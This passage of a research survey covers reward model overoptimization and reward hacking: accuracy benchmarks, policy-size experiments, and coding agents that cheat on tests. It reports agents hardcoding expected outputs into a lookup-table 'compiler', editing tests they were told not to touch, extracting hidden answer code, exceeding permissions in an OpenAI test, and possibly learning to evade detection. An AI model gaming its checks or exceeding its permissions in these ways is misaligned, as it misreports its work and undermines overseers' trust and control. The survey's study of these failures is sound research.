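| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 2.62σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 4.00σ |
| 30 million | 5.98σ | 5.02σ |

The first hundredfold increase in labels raises the bound by 24% or 53%, depending on p, and the second raises it by 16% or about 25%. These are limits on the gain, and an actual reward model may achieve more or less of the possible gain as its training set grows.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and also reweighted the same 8,192 answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They used no human labels and trained no policy, leaving both to future work. Training a policy matters especially for studying capability gaps, because reinforcement learning can lead a policy to often give answers that would probably never appear among the first 8,192 samples.

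### Does test accuracy predict robustness?

Most developers don't measure these curves for their own reward models because it takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) needed more than 500,000 model calls to measure overoptimization for one reward model. Developers usually report accuracy instead, which is the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set where the reward model scores the preferred answer higher.

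If a reward model's only flaw were normally distributed random error, its accuracy would determine what share of any rise in its score reflects real quality. For a model that ranks a fraction A of randomly chosen pairs correctly, that share would be sin²(π(A − ½)), which is one half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) calculated the same relationship numerically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and compared it with experiments.

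Researchers trained ten reward models, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, with different proportions of the training labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They then optimized one policy against a proxy and another directly against the gold model, and measured the first policy's gain in gold reward as a fraction of the second's. More accurate proxies generally led to better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

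Reward models with similar accuracy could still behave very differently, because optimization depends on which pairs a model gets wrong as well as how many. The gold reward hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably with nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels reversed. Random error alone should not cause such a fall, so Wen and colleagues suggest that other Goodhart effects were involved.

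The choice of test pairs partly explains why a reward model's accuracy differs from its robustness. Kim and colleagues tested 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics. They measured overoptimization up to best-of-1,024, as the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They then designed 16 static tests and calculated how much of the variation in overoptimization each test explained.

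One design followed RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and paired human-written solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Reward models' scores on this design explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimization with one policy and 1% with another. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written step-by-step solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could separate many pairs by style or length without checking the math.

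A better design drew three correct and three wrong answers from a variety of models, and counted a success only when every correct answer outscored every wrong one. It explained 94% of the variation with the first policy and 84% with the second. Static tests can therefore be informative when wrong answers are varied and resemble correct ones. However, the 94% is probably optimistic because it is the highest of 16 results on only 14 reward models. The designs that predicted overoptimization most closely were not the best at predicting how well policies performed after reinforcement learning.

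The source of the answers matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and varied how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own answers. The remaining comparisons used answers from a public dataset. A separate reward model supplied the gold scores. The two extremes ranked in opposite orders on the two kinds of answers:

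| Share of training prompts using the policy's answers | Accuracy on public answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

Reward models that did well on public answers but poorly on the policy's own answers tended to lead to reward hacking. A benchmark built from weaker models' answers may therefore not measure how often a reward model misses a stronger policy's more convincing mistakes.

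Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on answers sampled from the policy they later optimized. The results may differ because the researchers made their reward models differently. Reversing labels at random causes errors that don't depend on where an answer came from, whereas a reward model trained on answers from one source can be less accurate on answers from another.

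Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy usually produces, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time in their theorem scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance eightfold doubles the minimum time. In their experiment, they compressed the gold model's scores while keeping its rankings. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

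Slow improvement is a different problem from overoptimization. In the same experiment, a policy trained on an imperfect proxy could reach a higher gold reward during the first few passes over the data than one trained on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the proxy-trained policy's gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. For best-of-n, which depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

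A reward model's usefulness can also depend on which policy it trains. Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score raised proxy reward the most for every policy because the rewards it assigned were the most spread out, but it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward because it was inaccurate.

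Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) observe in *RewardBench 2* that progress in evaluating reward models has not made them correspondingly more useful in practice. Because some ranking mistakes do no damage, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each mistake by how much it would harm reinforcement learning. Across three families of language models, this weighted accuracy usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

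## Do larger policies overoptimize a learned reward model more?

Gao and colleagues compared only two policies and found that the one with five times as many parameters overoptimized its reward model by about the same amount as the smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested policies of four sizes, and the results depended on the kind of reward model. With one kind, larger policies reached higher quality. With the other, the largest policy also reached the highest quality, but its quality then began to decline much sooner than that of the smaller policies.

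### Two policies against reward models of the same size

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They repeated the reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results. Both policies were far larger than the first proxy, but only the 6-billion-parameter policy was larger than the second.

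The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less before its peak, most visibly with best-of-n. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps, so it probably took more steps to reach its peak. Gao and colleagues had thought that it might peak at a much smaller divergence, or learn more from each step.

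Although the gaps were equal, the larger policy's proxy score was less trustworthy. Its gold score rose less, so error made up a larger share of its rise in proxy score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap at the peak is 0.5 for both policies. If the smaller policy's gold score has risen by 1, its proxy score has risen by 1.5, and a third of that rise is error. If the larger policy's gold score has risen by only 0.5, its proxy score has risen by 1, and half of that is error. To reach a proxy gain of 1.5, the larger policy would have to move further from its starting point, which would widen its gap. So although policy size made little difference at equal KL divergence, the larger policy would probably do worse at equal proxy gain.

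Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues note that a closer study might find one. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger policy. If that policy had learned to exploit errors shared by the proxy and the gold model, the exploitation would have been measured as improvement. The paper does not specify whether both policies trained against the same proxy or against separate proxies, each trained on one policy's answers. Separate proxies could have learned to detect the larger policy's more convincing mistakes, which would make the comparison less like training a strong policy against an older reward model. The experiment also did not test policies that can deliberately manipulate their reward model.

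Gao and colleagues mention contradictory internal findings at OpenAI in a footnote on the page where the policy-size experiment begins. The footnote is about how many comparisons reward models need, not policy size.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the policy-size result, without retesting it, to help justify using a policy with only 410 million parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced Gao and colleagues' curves with openly available models. It varied the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons, but not the size of the policy.

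### Four policies and two kinds of judge

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which one is better, instead of giving each a score. Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds to judge short stories. Answer-Only judges, which give a verdict immediately, learned by imitating labelled verdicts. Thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first, were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. All the policies and judges were Qwen3 models.

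The gold measure was a 32-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge. Raychev and colleagues trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then used its verdicts on about 21,800 pairs as training labels for the smaller judges.

During training, each policy wrote two stories per prompt and a judge with fixed weights chose between them. The training algorithm then made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every 10 steps, the researchers collected new stories. They used the gold judge's comparisons to give each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating. A lead of 100 points means the gold judge should prefer the higher-rated snapshot's story about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

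The study covered eight pairings of policy and judge size, each with one Answer-Only run and one Thinking run. Four of the pairings used a judge with 4 billion parameters, with policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

With the Answer-Only judge, each larger policy reached a higher gold rating. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1736, even though it was twice the size of its judge, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1488. These peaks came at steps 450 and 420, respectively, so the runs may have been too short to show which policy would overoptimize more. The ratings also measure story quality rather than improvement, and the larger policies probably wrote better stories to begin with.

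With the Thinking judge, the largest policy again had the highest peak, but it peaked much earlier. The table shows when each policy peaked and how much higher its gold rating peaked when it trained with the Answer-Only judge.

| Policy size | When gold peaked with the Thinking judge | Answer-Only lead at the peak, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 | −134 to 49 |
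| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

At every size, the Thinking judges were more accurate than the Answer-Only judges on a fixed set of story pairs. Accuracy on a fixed set was therefore a poor guide here too, and a worse one as the policy grew. In a separate experiment that compared two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the earlier version was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%) but trained a better policy.

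The run that paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with a Thinking judge of the same size shows clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating, which is on a different scale from the ratings above, fell from 803 to 501. Under the gold judge, stories from step 320 would beat stories from step 460 about 85% of the time.

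The early peaks might occur because the policy becomes more capable than its judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 with a Thinking judge of its own size, but at steps 460 and 440 with Thinking judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters. However, if relative size were the whole explanation, the Thinking judges' disadvantage should shrink as the judges grow. For this policy, the Answer-Only lead was 41, 145, 135, 41 and 269 points with judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so it was greatest with the largest judge.

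Swapping the sizes of the policy and judge had opposite effects with the two kinds of judge. These are the average gold ratings of each run's five best snapshots:

| Kind of judge | 8-billion policy, 4-billion judge | 4-billion policy, 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-Only | 1645 | 1513 |
| Thinking | 1402 | 1488 |

With Answer-Only judges it was better to have the larger policy, and with Thinking judges it was better to have the larger judge.

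Overall, policy size was associated with performance at least as strongly as judge size. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs, which associated each doubling of policy size with 176 more points under Answer-Only judges and each doubling of judge size with 136. Under Thinking judges, the figures were 119 and 116. Increasing judge size still helped once the judge was larger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy did best with the 14-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that nothing special happens when the two sizes are equal. But the formula has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so its close fit is weak evidence for a general law.

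The main weakness of the study is its gold judge. It comes from the same model family as the proxies and gives verdicts in the same way as the Answer-Only proxies, so it may share preferences with them that human readers don't have. In the Answer-Only run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the gold peak opened with the same line. The gold judge may not have penalized repetition that a reader of many stories would dislike.

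Raychev and colleagues also asked a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to compare 80 pairs of stories from 4-billion-parameter policies at their gold peaks. It preferred the story from Answer-Only training 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. They ran each pairing only once with each kind of judge, so the intervals in the table do not include variation between training runs. They suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but do not claim to have shown why the peaks came earlier.

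### When the policy is its own reward model

Some training methods, known as direct alignment algorithms, do without a separate reward model. They take the Bayesian-update formula for the ideal policy π* under a KL penalty and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can fit the policy directly to labelled comparisons, treating β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) as its implicit reward. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). In ordinary DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons and no other model scores its answers. Raychev and colleagues also used the DPO formula, but a separate judge labelled new pairs of stories throughout training.

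Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms and seven values of β. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence had a similar error.

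Here, larger models overoptimized less. At the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, an algorithm that aims for a fixed margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that summary length alone accounted for more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features such as length.

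These results don't show whether a stronger policy exploits a given reward model less, because making the policy larger also makes its implicit reward model larger. The two are always the same size. Larger policies may do better here for the same reason that larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Reinforcement learning and direct alignment algorithms can also fail in different ways. Reinforcement learning fails when the reward model overrates new answers. A direct alignment algorithm that learns from fixed comparisons never scores new answers during training, and those comparisons don't determine how likely other answers should become. Rafailov and colleagues describe a prompt with three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the starting policy gives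 these two answers equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which appears in neither comparison, as long as the first two remain equally likely.

### Other comparisons of policy size

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger policies benefit less from training with a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues also found that the larger policy gained less. These smaller gains are not evidence that larger policies exploit the reward model more, since larger policies have less to gain.

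*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger policies earned more reference reward under a weak grader, but that undeserved credit grew at a comparable rate for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, although the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the most favourable conditions.

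Other experiments don't isolate the effect of policy size because they vary other factors along with it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, but it paired each policy with a proxy reward model of the same size and used a different gold model for the larger policies.

The main designs compare as follows:

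| Study | Policy parameters | Reward | Basis of comparison | Result for larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Reward model of 12 million or 3 billion | KL divergence | Smaller gain, with nearly the same peak and gap |
| Raychev and colleagues, Answer-Only | 0.6 to 8 billion | Judge of 4 billion | Training steps | Higher gold ratings |
| Raychev and colleagues, Thinking | 0.6 to 8 billion | Judge of 4 billion | Training steps | Earlier peaks for the two largest policies |
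| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Implicit reward of the policy itself | β and KL divergence | Less overoptimization |

Gao and colleagues' larger policy probably took more steps to reach its peak, whereas Raychev and colleagues' largest policy took fewer with the Thinking judge. The two results could still be compatible if the 8-billion-parameter policy moved further with each step, since it could then have peaked early in training but at the same KL divergence as the smaller policies. The experiment's surviving KL records can't show whether this happened, because the researchers can no longer fully reconstruct how the records were processed. Some of the recorded values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

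## Do more capable agents exploit hand-written rewards and tests more?

In an early set of simulations, more capable agents often exploited hand-written rewards more. But in several recent experiments, stronger language models cheated less often overall. The recent results are hard to interpret because a model that can do a task honestly gains less by cheating.

A hand-written reward is a formula or set of rules that a person chose, and a test suite is a program that runs code and checks its behavior. Neither improves as the policy improves, so both resemble a reward model with fixed weights. An experimenter can also read them and see what they leave out, which makes exploitation easier to recognize.

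### Larger networks in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks, not language models, in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws. Four gave the right goals the wrong weights, four left out a goal or used a substitute measure for it, and one measured the right thing over too small an area.

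The main measure of capability was network size, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. Larger networks got lower true reward with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size, as the policy switched to a different behaviour.

One of these switches happened in a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp. The policy controls the acceleration of the joining car, and simulated human drivers control the cars on the highway. The policy observes the positions and speeds of its own car and the cars just ahead and behind. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter, but the proxy uses average speed instead of commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway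 cars no longer had to make room, but average commute time also rose because the joining car stayed on the ramp.

To see why stopping increases the reward, suppose there are ten highway cars for each car on the ramp, and every car has one kilometre to travel.

| Behaviour | Average speed | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The ramp car merges and all 11 cars travel at 18 m/s | 18.0 m/s | 56 seconds |
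| The ramp car stands still for five minutes and the others travel at 20 m/s | 18.2 m/s | At least 73 seconds |

With only eight highway cars for each ramp car, stopping would lower the average speed to 17.8 m/s, and the proxy would favour merging.

Pan and colleagues judged 7 of 23 policies of different sizes from this task to be problematic and the rest acceptable. Their example of an acceptable policy had one hidden layer with four units. A network that small could presumably also learn to stop a car, so the larger networks may have differed from it in which behavior training found, rather than in what they could do.

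The merging task is an extreme case because it was the only one in which the proxy and true rewards were negatively correlated. In the other tasks, the correlation weakened during training but stayed positive. Larger networks still earned less true reward in some of those tasks, so a positive correlation doesn't make a proxy safe.

Some of the losses also depend on what the experimenters chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care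 use and average restrictions low. They did better on the proxy but lost true reward, because the proxy left out the political cost of acting before the public could see a crisis.

### Other measures of capability

Pan and colleagues also tested three other measures of capability, each in one simulation:

| Change | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Riverraid | Rises | Rises, then falls |
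| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Falls |
| More testing for infection, so less noisy observations | Pandemic | No clear change | Falls slightly |

In the traffic and pandemic experiments, the proxy score did not show that anything had changed. Training steps measure how long a policy has been optimized and are only a loose measure of capability. Increasing them can also have a different effect from increasing network size. On the Riverraid proxy in this table, which underweighted smooth movement, training longer eventually reduced the true reward, but using a larger network did not.

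Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the policy for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

Sudden switches are a problem for developers because tests on smaller policies may give no warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. On the merging task, a detector that averaged the differences had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. One that used the range of the differences had an AUC of 0.71 on that task but only 0.57 on another traffic task. None of their detectors worked well on every task.

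### Recent results that point the other way

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Coding agents had to build 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together.

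All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so this compares them at nearly equal proxy scores. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, although even the strongest passed a smaller share of the hidden tests than of the visible ones.

Most of the gap came from poor engineering rather than cheating. One agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each kind of query in separate code that could not share information. Zhao and colleagues do not think this was deliberate. Weaker models made more mistakes of this kind, so the trend mainly reflects skill at writing software.

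Clear exploits were rare, but one came from a leading agent, OpenAI's Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The finished "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher, so an agent that had never found this exploit might have ended up with the better program.

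A capable agent can also miss a requirement that its tests omit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, checking its work against a suite of over 900 valid programs. The compiler later passed 97.8% of the visible tests on SpecBench and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The earlier suite had never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid code.

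*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* is closer to reward-model training because it changes the policy's weights. It trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse risky ones. The scaling experiment used hand-written rules rather than learned rewards.

The simplest rule gave 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it gave −1.5 for refusing and 1.5 for answering. It detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", and did not check whether an answer was correct. A second rule used smaller scores for refusing and answering, and added points for words that also appeared in a reference answer. The gold judge was a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters. It labelled answers as hacking if, for example, they refused harmless questions or ignored the image.

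| Policy parameters | Hacking with the simple rule | Hacking with word matching added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With the simple rule, nearly all of the improvement had occurred by the time models reached 8 billion parameters. The test set had 320 questions, so the difference between the two largest models is only two or three answers.

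The scores may partly explain why larger models hacked less. Suppose a policy assigns probability p to a question being risky. Its expected score is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) if it refuses and −3p + 1.5(1 − p) if it answers. Refusing has the higher expected score whenever p is above one third, so a policy that cannot tell risky images from harmless ones should refuse many harmless questions. A larger model that reads images better would have less reason to refuse them, even if it pursued reward just as hard.

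Training could fail even when a model hacked less. After reinforcement learning with the simple rule, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than its earlier ones. The rule also deducted 0.01 points per word, which may have led models of every size to give shorter, less helpful answers.

In a separate stress test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. Good answers earned nothing, so a policy could not avoid hacking by being better at the task. Increasing the policy from 2 to 8 billion parameters reduced hacking from 67.2% to 45.5% with one training algorithm. With the other two, the rate stayed within 48–53% and 67–68%, respectively. Greater size was therefore a much less reliable protection against hacking when good answers went unrewarded.

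### Separating cheating from solving

If a model cheats only on tasks that it can't solve, then

overall cheating rate = share of tasks it cannot solve × share of those on which it cheats.

Suppose a weaker model fails half of a set of tasks and cheats on 10% of the ones it fails, so its overall cheating rate is 5%. A stronger model fails a tenth of the tasks but cheats on 40% of those, so its overall rate is 4%. The stronger model appears slightly less likely to cheat, even though it is four times as likely to cheat on a task it fails. If it failed half of a harder set of tasks and still cheated on 40% of those, its overall rate would be 20%.

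*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that how often agents exploit tests can depend heavily on the task. Coding agents were given programming problems along with test files that they could read and edit. Codex, running GPT-5, wrote expected answers directly into its code on 1 of 145 ordinary problems and on 4 of 9 problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. For some of those nine, an honest program had essentially no chance of passing. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but agents from Anthropic and Google also exploited the tests far more often on them.

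Across Anthropic's reasoning models, Gabor and colleagues found that hacking fell as the models solved more problems. They note that a fixed benchmark can't rule out that hacking has just moved to harder tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) similarly reports that, in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, agents hacked less when larger datasets made an honest solution easier to find, although they still hacked more than half the time on average.

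Developers also give stronger models harder tasks. In SpecBench, the gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but stronger models could lose some of their advantage as they take on larger projects.

One way to remove the confound is to make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed coding tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed had cheated. On tasks in large code repositories, more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests. This is better evidence than a falling overall rate, but passing an impossible test takes skill, and a model that tries to cheat and fails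 is counted as honest.

The models also exploited the tests in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 sometimes redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded, or changed a function's answer based on how many times the test had called it. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to.

Training and instructions can apparently counteract any tendency for more capable models to cheat more. The newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. On simpler tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5% of the benchmark's tasks.

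### How cheating distorts a capability measurement

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered the same problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

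| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, evidently because the model had cheated on every attempt at them. This fits the idea that cheating shifts to harder tasks.

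The same uncertainty affects any graph of hacking against capability. A researcher who measures capability by test scores, without excluding passes gained by cheating, will overestimate the capability of the models that cheat most successfully.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and it measures a different behaviour from METR's. METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The fall to zero could reflect better training, but one test can't rule out that the newer model learned to avoid detection.

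### What applies to learned reward models

Unlike policies trained against a reward model, the agents in the coding studies did not train on the tests they exploited. They brought whatever tendency to cheat they already had and searched for a solution during the task. These studies therefore show what a strong model does when it encounters a flawed grader, but repeated training against the same grader could produce much more exploitation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Models that played a series of games and could remember earlier ones often needed several games to find an exploit, but they almost always used it again afterwards, which reinforcement learning would reward.

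Pan and colleagues trained their policies on the proxies, but from scratch. A language model starts with much of the skill it needs and with habits from earlier training, so we can't use the network sizes at which their policies switched behaviour to predict the size at which a language model might. Sudden switches could still occur with learned reward models, since Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, which would usually be too few to reveal one.

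Hand-written rewards also make different mistakes from learned reward models. Average speed leaves out the car on the ramp whichever policy it scores, and a developer who notices this can rewrite the formula. In the multimodal study, the simple rule gave 2 points for refusing a question of uncertain risk and 0.5 for answering it. The second rule changed the score for refusing to −0.2. A learned reward model has no explicit rule for a developer to edit, and a stronger policy's unfamiliar answers can expose new mistakes in it.

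Coding agents can sometimes read or edit their tests, whereas a policy usually can't change its reward model. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Hiding the grader gives less protection in reward-model training, because the policy can learn from the scores without seeing how the grader works.

The solving confound applies fully to learned rewards, so experiments with them also need tasks that neither policy can solve. Experiments with hand-written graders can use a more capable policy, but because a formula or a test suite has no skill at the task, they can't show whether a more skilled grader would be harder to exploit.

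## Does the capability gap or the judge's own accuracy set how far hacking goes?

How far a policy hacks its judge seems to depend more on the judge than on the difference in skill between the two. But the evidence comes from small models and barely covers the case of most interest, a judge clearly weaker than the policy. Wang trained two policies against a range of judges to compare the two explanations. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that overtook its judge, but they used only one policy, so their results fit either explanation.

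### Two accounts and why they are hard to separate

Hacking may depend on how far the policy's skill exceeds the judge's. In that case, any judge is safe to use with a weak enough policy and unsafe with a strong enough one. Hacking may instead depend only on how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, in which case a stronger policy would hack the same judge no more than a weaker one would.

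If the capability gap sets how far hacking goes, developers have to replace the judge whenever the policy improves enough. If the judge's own accuracy sets it, an accurate judge stays useful for longer, and making it more accurate helps even when it is already more capable than the policy.

Most experiments can't separate the effect of the capability gap from the effect of the judge's accuracy. Using a weaker judge with the same policy lowers the judge's accuracy and changes the gap at the same time. Using a stronger policy with the same judge is better, but the judge may also be less accurate on a stronger policy's answers.

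A crossed design trains several policies against each of several judges. Suppose skill could be measured on a single scale, with policies at 1 and 2 and judges at 2 and 3. The judge leads by 1 both when the weaker policy trains against the weaker judge and when the stronger policy trains against the stronger judge. If the capability gap sets how far hacking goes, it should go equally far in both cases, but if the judge's own accuracy does, it should go less far with the stronger judge.

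### A model of oversight by skill difference

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a formula that covers both accounts. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. If these ratings are E_O and E_A,

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400)).

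They then related each rating to the model's general ability, g, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. In their model, a rating stays flat until the player has enough ability to play the game at all, rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. On the straight part, with intercepts a and slopes m, the difference in ratings can be written as

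E_A − E_O = (a_A − a_O) + m_A(g_A − g_O) + (m_A − m_O)g_O.

If the two slopes are equal, the last term disappears and only the gap in general ability matters. If m_A is zero, the adversary's ability has no effect and only the overseer's matters, as in the judge account.

For example, if both slopes are 1 and the intercepts are equal, an overseer 400 points less capable than its adversary wins 9% of the time, even after both gain 200 points of capability. If the adversary's slope is 0 instead, an overseer that starts with an even chance of winning wins 76% of the time after both gain 200 points.

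The four games had different slopes:

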